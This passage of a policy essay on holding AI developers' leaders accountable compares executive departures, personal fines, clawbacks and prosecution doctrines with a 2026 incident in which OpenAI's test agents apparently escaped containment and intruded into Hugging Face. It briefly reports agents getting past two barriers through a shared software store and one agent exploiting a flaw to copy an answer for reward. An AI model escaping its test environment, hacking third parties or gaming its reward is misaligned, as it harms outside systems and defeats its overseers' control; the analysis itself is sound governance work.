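After the defence secretary Liam Fox resigned in 2011, Dewan explained that prime ministers often wait until a controversy has clearly hurt them in the polls before a minister goes, which tends to happen if the press pursues the story into a second week. The government's popularity then normally returns to its earlier level. Whether a minister goes therefore depends partly on how long the story lasts, and neither that nor the recovery in popularity has much to do with whether the department is now better run.

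For companies, the usual measure is the share price. *Of Scapegoats and Signals* (Gangloff, Connelly and Shook, 2015) examined how investors reacted when companies replaced their chief executives after misstating their accounts. Companies that brought in an outsider got a positive reaction of 3.85%. Investors reacted worst when the company appointed an interim chief executive or named no successor, and the paper warned boards against symbolic removals when nobody is ready to take over. It also found that a company could manage investors successfully either by making a scapegoat of its management or by signalling change, while approaches in between did worse. Because scapegoating also worked, a rising share price may not be evidence of reform.

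The type of failure also seems to matter. Connelly, Shook and colleagues (2021) distinguish failures of competence from failures of integrity. Investors welcomed an outsider after either kind. They were indifferent to insiders and interim leaders after a failure of competence, but after a failure of integrity they liked interim leaders and disliked the promotion of an insider. Misstating accounts sounds like a failure of integrity, so this result on interim leaders is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. The results may differ because this study used hypothetical cases, whereas the earlier one used real share prices. The July intrusion could be either kind of failure, depending on whether OpenAI's executives understood the warnings.

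Investors also compare a dismissal with what the company has already told them. The management researcher Hersel and colleagues studied S&P 1500 companies and ran an experiment with invented scenarios. Hersel told Fortune (2023) that shareholders become alarmed if a company attributes an accounting problem to a change of computer systems and then fires its finance chief a few weeks later. An AI developer that calls an incident a technical problem and later dismisses its head of research would make investors suspicious too, unless it also explained why its explanation had changed.

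A study summarised by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance found that directors connected with the forced removal of a chief executive lost votes when they next stood for re-election, apparently because shareholders took the removal as a sign of poor supervision rather than vigilance. A quiet retirement is therefore safer for the directors, even when it leaves everyone else unsure of what happened.

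None of these studies measured safety. A government can become more popular without any change in how its departments work. A share price reflects what investors expect to earn, and they might well welcome a new chief executive who planned to run dangerous tests faster.

Studies that follow accident rates after a leader leaves are hard to find, probably because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a company has a bad incident in one year out of five and fires its chief executive after each one. About four in five of the successors will get through their first year without an incident, even if the firings achieve nothing. Hospitals offer better data because they treat so many patients. *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Katharina Janke, Carol Propper and Raffaella Sadun, 2019) used chief executives' moves between English public hospitals to estimate how much difference each one made.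 It looked at a wide range of results, including clinical ones, and found little evidence that individual chief executives affected them. This gives no support to the idea that replacing the chief executive is enough, though an English hospital differs greatly from an AI developer, since the government sets many of its priorities and its chief executive has less freedom than Sam Altman has at OpenAI.

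### Boeing and Cruise

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing's board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 above Oregon, though nobody died. The NTSB found that the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts meant to hold the panel in place, and it blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately.

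Muilenburg had controlled only part of what went wrong. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011, four years before he became chief executive, but he was in charge when it entered service and when Boeing kept defending it after the first crash. His successor, David Calhoun, had sat on the board since 2009, so he had helped oversee the company throughout this period.

The 2024 accident does not prove that Muilenburg's dismissal did nothing. It came from faulty assembly, whereas the earlier ones came from faulty design, and nobody knows how Boeing would have fared had he stayed. Boeing had also made structural changes, such as creating a permanent board committee on safety, so the effect of his departure can't be isolated. But other evidence suggests that the company's habits had not changed enough. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes reported a disconnect between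 Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff on safety culture. The panel had begun its work before the 2024 accident, so hindsight is less likely than usual to have influenced its findings.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a self-driving car company that General Motors controlled. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Three weeks later California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging. The chief executive and co-founder, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and Cruise dismissed nine more leaders in December, including its chief operating officer and its head of legal affairs.

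The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, published its report in January 2024. Cruise staff had known about the dragging when they met regulators the day after the crash. They tried to play the video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and relied on it to reveal the dragging instead of mentioning it aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that staff had meant to deceive anyone.

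The departures at Cruise fit the failure better than Boeing's did. Much of the trouble lay in how senior people dealt with regulators, and several of those responsible left. The investigation also continued after Vogt's resignation. In 2024 Cruise hired a new chief safety officer and a chief executive from outside. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing the cost and the competition, so nobody can say whether the new team would have run a safer service.

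### When a board cannot remove the leader

Cruise had a parent company that could withstand a dispute with its founder, but OpenAI's board had no such backing when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. The board had the legal power to remove him, and Altman had no significant stake in the company with which to outvote it. The directors said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Communications Chief Exits*, 93% of employees threatened to quit. Altman returned within five days.

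Most of Altman's power came from other people's interests. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a high price, and many believed in him. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. The board had not prepared employees or Microsoft for his removal. It also named one interim chief executive on the Friday and another by the Monday, which is roughly the arrangement that investors in the restatement study liked least.

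According to OpenAI's summary, a later review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But the consequences would apply to a safety dispute as well. Three of the four directors who removed Altman left the board, so the consequences fell on members of the forum rather than on the person they had tried to hold to account. By May 2024, according to Samuel, in *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, at least five more of the company's most safety-conscious employees had quit or been pushed out, besides the two leaders of its long-term safety team. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, was still asking questions from outside the company in July 2026. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes her saying that OpenAI should share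 far more about the intrusion so that others can learn from it.

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its directors cannot in practice dismiss him against his will.

A board that wants a credible power to remove its chief executive has to prepare before a crisis. It needs a successor who has agreed to serve and findings it can show to staff and investors, preferably from people the chief executive did not choose. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, employees had only a brief explanation to weigh against their support for a leader they knew. Fewer of them might have signed the letter threatening to leave if they had seen a published account of ignored warnings. That is speculation, and people with a lot of money at stake may not be sympathetic to such a report.

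### Who has left OpenAI since July

The departure of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, is not evidence that anyone was held to account for the Hugging Face intrusion. Reports of his exit appeared on 10 and 11 July, more than a week before OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, ties the exit to a reorganisation that merged the safety and research teams.

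The reorganisation may matter more than the departure. OpenAI's safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice-president of research and safety. Stan notes that this was the second time in under two years that the company had put safety under a research leader. Under the EU code of practice, the executive who monitors risk should not also run research. OpenAI may have given the job of monitoring risk to someone else, but an investigator should ask who holds it.

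Many other senior people left over the summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer, the head of ethics, the chief futurist and Altman's deputy, who had been on leave for health reasons. It attributes the changes mainly to strategy before an expected stock-market listing, and one of its sources called them an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the chief revenue officer in August to tell her that her time there was ending. She had no obvious connection with hacking tests. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*, the head of data centres had also left by the start of September, after the company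 divided his job among three other executives.

As of early December, OpenAI had not publicly linked any executive's departure to the incident, and no executive had said they were leaving because of it. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers, but it said this was over how they had handled sensitive information, and none of them ran the company. Some of the summer's exits may have been related to the intrusion, with everyone involved preferring to talk about strategy. If so, outsiders can't learn anything from those exits or be reassured by them, because they don't know that the exits were penalties.

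The turnover also makes the investigation harder. In July, OpenAI broke up its team for assessing catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that the company decided to hold back some of its work only later, in August, but says this sequence does not prove the two are connected. But the people who could explain what the safety teams knew in May and June are now scattered, some at other companies, and an inquiry has to track them down.

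### Resigning in protest

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that the consequences of the inevitable errors are growing as its models become more capable. He cited OpenAI's failure to keep its AI under control during testing. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) calls Robinson the company's former safety lead, which could lead a hurried reader to think that the person in charge of safety had resigned over the intrusion. Nothing published suggests that Robinson ran the tests or could have stopped them.

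His main argument, as Constantin (2026) summarises it in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, is that AI companies should copy nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Redundancy is attractive because if each of two barriers fails once in a hundred attempts, and they fail independently, both will fail together only once in ten thousand. Uber gave up such a layer when it stopped putting a second employee in its test cars.

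Safety barriers are hard to make independent of each other. At OpenAI, the agents' message board and their route to the internet ran through the same software store, so one weakness defeated two protections. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that extra safety devices also make a system more complicated, which creates new ways for it to fail. He began with Three Mile Island, which had plenty of backup systems. Robinson's comparison is good, but it supports using barriers that fail for different reasons, and just adding more barriers might not help much.

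OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside testers and making the kinds of security and monitoring improvements it had promised in August, so the reply isn't evidence that the resignation changed anything. Constantin also mentions that, in the same week, the company shelved the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests. This is some evidence against Robinson's description of a company sprinting from one launch to the next, although this was only one decision and he was describing a habit.

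Others had made similar complaints before Robinson. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. In February 2026 the researcher Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in the *New York Times*, according to 10News' *AI safety shake-up*. Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI amid its deal with the Pentagon, though Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* describes the parting as friendly. Robinson described a very similar problem more than two years after Leike did, so Leike's resignation presumably did not fix it.

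Resigning in protest can also reduce safety. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, which removes its best critics. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had left OpenAI with far fewer researchers working on long-term safety. Anyone considering resigning has to weigh what they could say from outside against what they could still prevent from inside. An engineer with the authority to stop a test can probably do more for safety by staying than by speaking to the press.

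A resignation may have more effect when employees who stay support it. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two serving employees publicly confirmed parts of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Readers could then discount the idea that Coxon was merely disgruntled. But these statements were about the general danger of AI, not about who had made which decision. A departing employee who can hand over a dated warning is much more useful to an investigator than one who has only a strong opinion.

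### When a departure helps

A departure is most likely to help if the leader controlled the cause of the failure. At OpenAI, that would be whoever chose what training rewarded, what the monitoring covered, or when to restart the tests. Sabin describes one case from OpenAI's report in which an agent exploited a flaw to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer, and received a reward for success. Dismissing the head of security would not fix that problem. Someone who ignored repeated warnings or misled the board should go even if every technical fault has been repaired, because the company would otherwise depend on that person's judgement again.

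The successor also needs a different mandate, and the board should write it down. A new head of research who inherits the same release dates, bonus targets and monitoring budget will face the same temptations. If the board wants slower tests, it has to say which deadlines may slip and who can no longer overrule the monitoring staff. An outsider may find it easier to question old decisions than an insider like Calhoun did, but an outsider told to catch up with a competitor could easily be worse.

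The investigation also has to continue after the leader has gone, though Thompson warned that it often stops then. Before anyone leaves, the board should secure their messages and devices, get a written promise to cooperate with investigators, and make sure that no severance agreement stops them from talking to regulators. It should also wait for the findings before settling any payment it could still withhold. If the inquiry clears the person who left, the board should say so publicly.

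## Penalties for individuals: lost pay, fines, bans and prosecution

The main argument for penalizing individuals is that a leader who leaves after a safety failure often keeps the pay they earned by taking the risk, while shareholders pay the company's fine. Suppose an executive at an AI developer rushes a dangerous test to secure a $2 million bonus, and a regulator later fines the company $100 million. If the executive owns 0.1% of the shares, their part of the fine is $100,000, and they are still $1.9 million better off.

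Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI who used to run a company selling hair-growth supplements, argues for personal accountability in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026). Tsetis says personal liability in the supplement business was a reason to look for risks that weren't on any checklist and to make sure bad news reached leadership early. The article asks for consequences when leaders knowingly release dangerous systems, ignore warnings, hide problems or underfund their safety teams, but not after every failure. A tribunal could establish most of that conduct from documents, but underfunding is much vaguer because any safety team could use more money.

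Company fines still have some effect on managers. After a company pays a fine, its directors have a reason to discipline whoever caused it, and they can usually find out who that was more easily than a regulator can. But this depends on the board being willing and able to act against its own managers.

### Small, likely penalties and large, unlikely ones

A penalty deters someone only if they think they might receive it. Suppose an executive who skips a safety check has a 1% chance of losing $10 million, an expected cost of $100,000. A 50% chance of losing $500,000 has an expected cost of $250,000, although the penalty is one-twentieth the size. If skipping the check earns an extra $150,000 bonus, a purely calculating executive would skip it under the $10 million penalty but do it under the $500,000 one.

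Real executives don't calculate like this. Some would dread losing $10 million so much that even a 1% chance would stop them, while others would treat 1% as zero, particularly if the penalty would arrive five years later. Prison also differs from a financial penalty because nobody can insure against it. But the arithmetic does show why a penalty may be unlikely. Suppose the failure has a 50% chance of being discovered, investigators then have a 10% chance of showing who made the decision, and the authorities then have a 20% chance of penalising that person. The overall chance of a penalty is 1%. If the company had recorded in advance who was responsible, the 10% might become 80%. The overall chance would then rise to 8%, and the expected cost of the $10 million penalty would rise from $100,000 to $800,000, without the law becoming any harsher.

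### How Britain made senior bankers answerable

Britain took roughly this approach after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to penalise senior bankers because committees had made so many of the decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. It has three main parts:

1. A firm names a person for each senior function and gives them a written statement of responsibilities. A regulator has to approve them for the most senior posts.
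2. Each senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules.
3. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was responsible. It must then show that this person did less than someone in that post could reasonably have done. It can fine them, censure them publicly or ban them from the industry.

Firms also have to certify each year that certain less senior employees are fit for their jobs, and basic conduct rules apply to nearly everyone. Parliament intended to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the government abandoned that plan after the industry objected. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators, forbids firms to pay their employees' fines or insure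 against them, because either would make the fines nearly worthless as a deterrent.

### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform over a single weekend. The data transferred correctly, but online, mobile, telephone and branch systems broke down, and TSB took about eight months to fix everything. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) is the closest thing to a worked example of how a regulator might treat a technical executive at an AI company.

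The PRA had little need to investigate who was responsible, because Abarca's role was already documented. His statement of responsibilities covered the design and management of the move and TSB's relationship with SABIS, the sister company that was building the platform. TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would cause instability.

TSB had planned to switch over in November 2017 but postponed with Abarca's support. Nearly a month before it had finished working out a new schedule, it told the public to expect the move in early 2018. The work soon fell behind, and TSB departed from parts of its testing plan to keep to the date. Each of the few services it had already moved had run into trouble, but Abarca did not have anyone formally reassess whether SABIS could cope with the rest.

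About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent a letter expressing confidence in the platform. Some tests were unfinished, and parts of the letter described what SABIS and its suppliers expected to happen rather than work they had completed. Abarca assured the board in one paragraph that he was satisfied the letter could be relied on. TSB did not include the letter in the board's papers.

The PRA fined Abarca because his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job, a standard close to the substitution test that safety investigators use. It did not find that he had been reckless or dishonest, and it accepted that he had believed throughout that the bank would move only when it was ready.

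Under a similar rule for AI developers, a regulator examining OpenAI's restart on 7 July would start with the executive whose written responsibilities covered the tests. It would ask what assurance the executive had obtained that the rebuilt software store would contain the agents, and whether that assurance described tests engineers had finished or only what they expected. It would also ask whether anyone had reassessed the whole arrangement after the alert on 27 June and the takeover in July. The executive might have good answers, but the regulator could reach a decision without proving that anyone intended harm or foresaw the intrusion.

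The penalty was modest. The PRA started with 15% of Abarca's annual income of £777,357, or £116,600, and reduced this by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. It considered increasing the fine as a deterrent but decided not to. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reports that TSB itself paid £48.65 million in fines, about 600 times as much, and £32.7 million to compensate customers. The article also reports that the failings affected 5.2 million customers, but according to the notice, that was roughly the bank's entire customer base, and 1.9 million suffered disruption.

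### Has the British regime worked?

The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to the law firm Macfarlanes, which expected more fines within a year or two. Published penalties have remained rare. Some of the best-known, against the former Barclays chief executive Jes Staley, were not for bad risk management. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The FCA later banned him from senior posts in finance over a letter in which Barclays misled the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025.

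A small number of fines could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators find these cases too slow and difficult to bring. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, the great majority of firms it surveyed thought it had improved behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were describing their own conduct to their regulator and there was no comparison group.

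The government and the regulators are now making the regime lighter. A review announced in December 2022 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) led to a first set of changes in April 2026. According to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), the overall aim is to halve the regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability. The larger changes need legislation. Forvis Mazars (*PS26/6*, 2026) expects them to include taking the certification system and the requirement to recertify staff every year out of primary legislation.

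According to Reed Smith (2026), firms told the regulators that the regime was broadly effective, but that approvals, certification and routine administration were too burdensome. The statements of responsibility made the TSB case possible, and preparing a dozen of them would take an AI developer little work. Certifying thousands of engineers every year would take far more, and Britain itself now seems to doubt the benefit.

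### Taking back pay at Wells Fargo

A board can also penalise individuals without a regulator, by withholding pay or clawing it back. The largest well-known example is Wells Fargo, an American bank whose staff opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised, because managers had set them sales targets they could not meet honestly. In the five years to September 2016, the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees, most of them fairly junior. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran their division, was about to retire with shares and options worth tens of millions of dollars.

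The board acted against its executives only after the scandal became public and senators questioned the chief executive, John Stumpf, at a televised hearing. It first cancelled about $41 million of Stumpf's unvested shares and $19 million of Tolstedt's. After an internal investigation, it took another $28 million from Stumpf and about $47 million from Tolstedt. In 2020, the federal bank regulator fined Stumpf $17.5 million and banned him from banking for life.

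These sums are large even for very rich people, but the board collected them late. Managers had known about fake accounts for years, and a newspaper had reported on the sales pressure in 2013. An executive who watched the bank dismiss thousands of tellers in the meantime could reasonably have concluded that only employees far below executive rank would be punished.

Much of the money also came from awards that the executives had not yet received, and cancelling these is far easier than recovering cash. An AI developer that wants this option has to write it into contracts before anything goes wrong. US stock exchange rules require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses after correcting misstated accounts, but not after a safety failure such as a model escaping from a test. The contract should therefore name safety failures as a trigger, delay part of each award for several years,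 and let the board freeze it during an investigation. Microsoft has partly done this by linking executives' pay to security.

Clawback has less effect on leaders who, like Sam Altman in 2023, have no significant stake in the company to lose.

### Prosecuting the person in charge

American law has an unusually strict form of personal liability for executives in the food and drug industries. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors can convict an executive of a misdemeanor without proving that the executive took part in the violation or knew about it. Prosecutors must show that the executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to use it.

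The leading case is *United States v. Park*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1975. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rats in its Baltimore warehouse, warned the company, and later found more. Park said he had delegated the matter to subordinates he trusted. But inspectors had already written to him about similar conditions in Philadelphia, so he had reason to doubt the company's system for keeping warehouses clean. The jury convicted him and the court fined him $250. Executives can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

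Courts have since imposed heavier sentences. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, two executives of an Iowa egg company, Jack and Peter DeCoster, each received three months in prison under the doctrine, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. The doctrine is harder to justify when the penalty is prison rather than a $250 fine for failing to supervise a warehouse. Many people would object to imprisoning executives without requiring prosecutors to prove they knew of the danger, even when, as in that case, the judges thought the executives had been careless.

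The doctrine applies only to certain statutes, mainly on food, drugs and the environment, and none of them is an AI law. Its logic would extend to AI fairly easily, though. An executive who restarts a test after a first breach, relying on the same team and the same kind of assurance, is in much the same position as Park was after Philadelphia. Legislators who want to use the doctrine for AI would do best to apply it to a few specific duties, such as reporting incidents or keeping monitoring switched on, and to limit the penalty to a fine.

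### Which penalties reduce violations

Research on deterrence supports harsh punishment less than its advocates might expect. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the studies available up to summer 2012. According to Simon Goudie's plain-language summary, regulatory measures such as inspections have a small but consistent deterrent effect on individuals.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), the same group's journal version of the 2014 review, combined 80 estimates from 58 studies and sorted them into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and mixtures of these. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Mixtures did better, and the paper recommends combining measures. 3ie, an organisation that assesses research reviews, has high confidence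 in the 2014 version but low confidence in the 2016 version, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

The studies don't show that punishing executives is ineffective. Courts seldom imprison executives for corporate offences, so researchers have few cases to study, and a statistically insignificant result may reflect a lack of data. The studies also combine very different offences, from pollution to price-fixing.

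Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied personal liability more directly in *For Richer, for Poorer*, which covers New England bankers between 1867 and 1880. States had passed laws protecting a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Bankers who married later had less to lose if their bank failed, and their banks took more risks and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. This is good evidence that personal liability changes decisions. However, these bankers lost money almost automatically when their bank failed, while an executive facing a modern regulator may be investigated for years first and has a much better chance of paying nothing.

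Publicity can deter too. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson (2020) examined the US workplace safety agency's practice of issuing press releases about fines above a certain size. Nearby workplaces in the same industry then committed fewer violations, and one press release improved compliance about as much as 210 inspections. The press releases shamed companies, so the study doesn't show that naming an executive would work as well, but it does suggest that keeping settlements secret loses much of a penalty's deterrent effect.

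Penalties can also lead people to replace one kind of misconduct with another. Chan and colleagues (2015) found that companies that adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts manipulated their accounts less but relied more on other ways to hit profit targets, such as cutting research spending. Similarly, if an AI developer claws back pay only after a reported incident, managers could become less willing to have incidents reported.

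### Which AI laws reach individuals

As of December 2026, the main AI safety laws penalise companies. Several bills in the US Congress would go further.

| Law or bill | Status | Who could face a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Large developers: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Providers: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
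| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | Developers, plus prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, July 2026 | Fines of up to $20 million a day |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate bill, autumn 2026 | Developers and operators of agents, under criminal and civil law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill, autumn 2026 | Prison for up to 20 years, including for executives |

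State laws can cover fewer people than their wording suggests. The New York State Legislature defines a "person" to include an individual, but a large developer must have annual revenue above $500 million, which in practice means a company. Among the selected federal AI bills it tracks, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted by August. That act allows prison sentences for publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but it does not cover how executives run tests.

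None of the enacted AI laws in the table would penalise whoever restarted OpenAI's tests for that decision, and existing hacking law probably would not either. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not expect charges under the current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, partly disagreed, arguing that after several such incidents a company can no longer claim it didn't know what its agents might do.

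Kajunju's argument gets stronger with each incident, but an executive may know that agents sometimes hack other companies without knowing that a particular agent is about to enter a particular system. A jury might infer that knowledge if the developer had rerun a test with the same controls. That inference would be harder if engineers had repaired the controls and the repair failed, which is roughly what happened in July.

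Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close this gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley planned to make companies liable for "reckless design". A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes broader terms, under which a developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. "Should have known" is a term from negligence law. Every leading developer now knows that its models can hack, so liability would depend mostly on what a court considered "reasonable safeguards". Murphy said executives could go to jail, but the published summary doesn't explain how prosecutors would move from a company's liability to an individual's.

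The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is narrower and clearer. It would let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison. Executives would have little excuse, because they would have seen the order. But the provision would not have covered the decisions in July, since no order existed. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports like those that California, New York and Illinois have passed.

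*Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) describes a much more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would make building superintelligence a crime and freeze advanced AI development until a new federal regulator existed. The bill would punish people for what they build, however carefully they build it, so it would do little to separate careful managers from careless ones.

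Some proposals would limit liability instead. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill, a developer that published its safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. That would excuse a company for the kind of failure for which Abarca was fined £81,620.

### Naming senior officers at AI developers

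Under a fairly simple proposal based on the British regime, each large developer would tell a regulator which executive was responsible for internal tests, for containing and monitoring models, and for reporting incidents. If the company broke a safety rule, that executive would face a penalty unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The EU code of practice already provides for developers to define such responsibilities, but without personal penalties. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

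One alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not anyone was careless. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, recommended this to the Senate, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill. Strict liability compensates victims without a long argument about who decided what. But the shareholders pay, so an additional measure is needed to reach the executive with the $2 million bonus.

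One serious objection to naming officers is that companies will choose a scapegoat. A developer could name a head of safety who has no power to stop a test, and let that person take the penalty, much as Uber's safety driver did after the crash in Tempe. The rule should therefore hold responsible whoever controls the activity and its budget. If the head of research can overrule the head of safety, the head of research should be the named officer.

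Another objection is that penalties will frighten managers into producing paperwork instead of improving safety. The SABIS letter illustrates the problem, since it reassured everyone but established very little. If regulators accept signed assurances at face value, managers will produce many more of them. The PRA's response shows a remedy, because it examined whether Abarca had questioned the letter and gave him little credit for having one.

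The third objection is that talented people will refuse these jobs or move to countries with weaker rules. Nobody has good evidence on how many would. Tsetis points out that personal liability did not stop the supplement company from growing into a multi-billion-dollar business, but this is a single success story told by the company's founder. Banks in London still find senior managers, but they pay them well and the managers are unlikely to be fined. AI developers are probably most at risk of losing safety and security staff, who have less power than a chief executive and could earn similar money in a job without the liability. This is another reason to keep the list of named officers short and senior.

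### Matching the penalty to the conduct

Penalties should depend on what someone knew and did, with the amount of harm affecting mainly how severe they are within each category.

- **An honest mistake, or following a bad procedure.** No penalty. This probably covers most of the people on call in June and July.
- **A senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps.** A lost bonus and, where a regulator has the power, a fine large enough to matter. The TSB fine was about a tenth of one year's income, which seems low for someone who could gain more than that by meeting a deadline.
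- **A manager who understood a serious danger and ignored it.** Dismissal, clawback of several years' awards and a ban from similar posts. Prosecution is reasonable if people were badly hurt or the manager defied a direct order to stop.
- **Anyone who hides a failure, destroys records, or lies to investigators, regulators or the board.** Dismissal and, for deceiving the authorities, prosecution, even if the original failure was innocent and did little damage.

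Concealment deserves the harshest treatment because it stops every other kind of accountability from working, and punishing it doesn't threaten anyone who admits an honest mistake. It is also easier to prove than the underlying misconduct. Staley lost his career in finance over a misleading letter. Tolstedt was never convicted over the fake accounts, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation.

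Technology executives already risk prosecution, which Tsetis overlooks in claiming that no law holds AI's leaders personally accountable. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach at Uber. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing that investigation and concealing a crime, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time of the payment, had known about it but faced no charges, so even a sound prosecution can miss a more senior executive who shares the blame.

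The same commission has now subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. An executive at either company who deleted messages or gave false answers could be committing a serious federal crime, even if every decision about the tests was lawful. Nothing in the public record suggests anyone has done so.

The biggest gap in these penalties is that no authority can ban people who run AI laboratories from the industry. A bank regulator could ban Stumpf from banking for life, but someone dismissed by one AI developer for hiding a breach could join another the next month. Until legislators create a power to ban, developers could copy a more modest British rule that requires financial firms to disclose a former employee's serious misconduct when a new employer asks for a reference.

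## Keeping staff willing to report problems

Penalties may make people more careful, but they also make people afraid to report what they have seen. A company that punishes mistakes harshly can therefore lose the information it needs to prevent the next failure.

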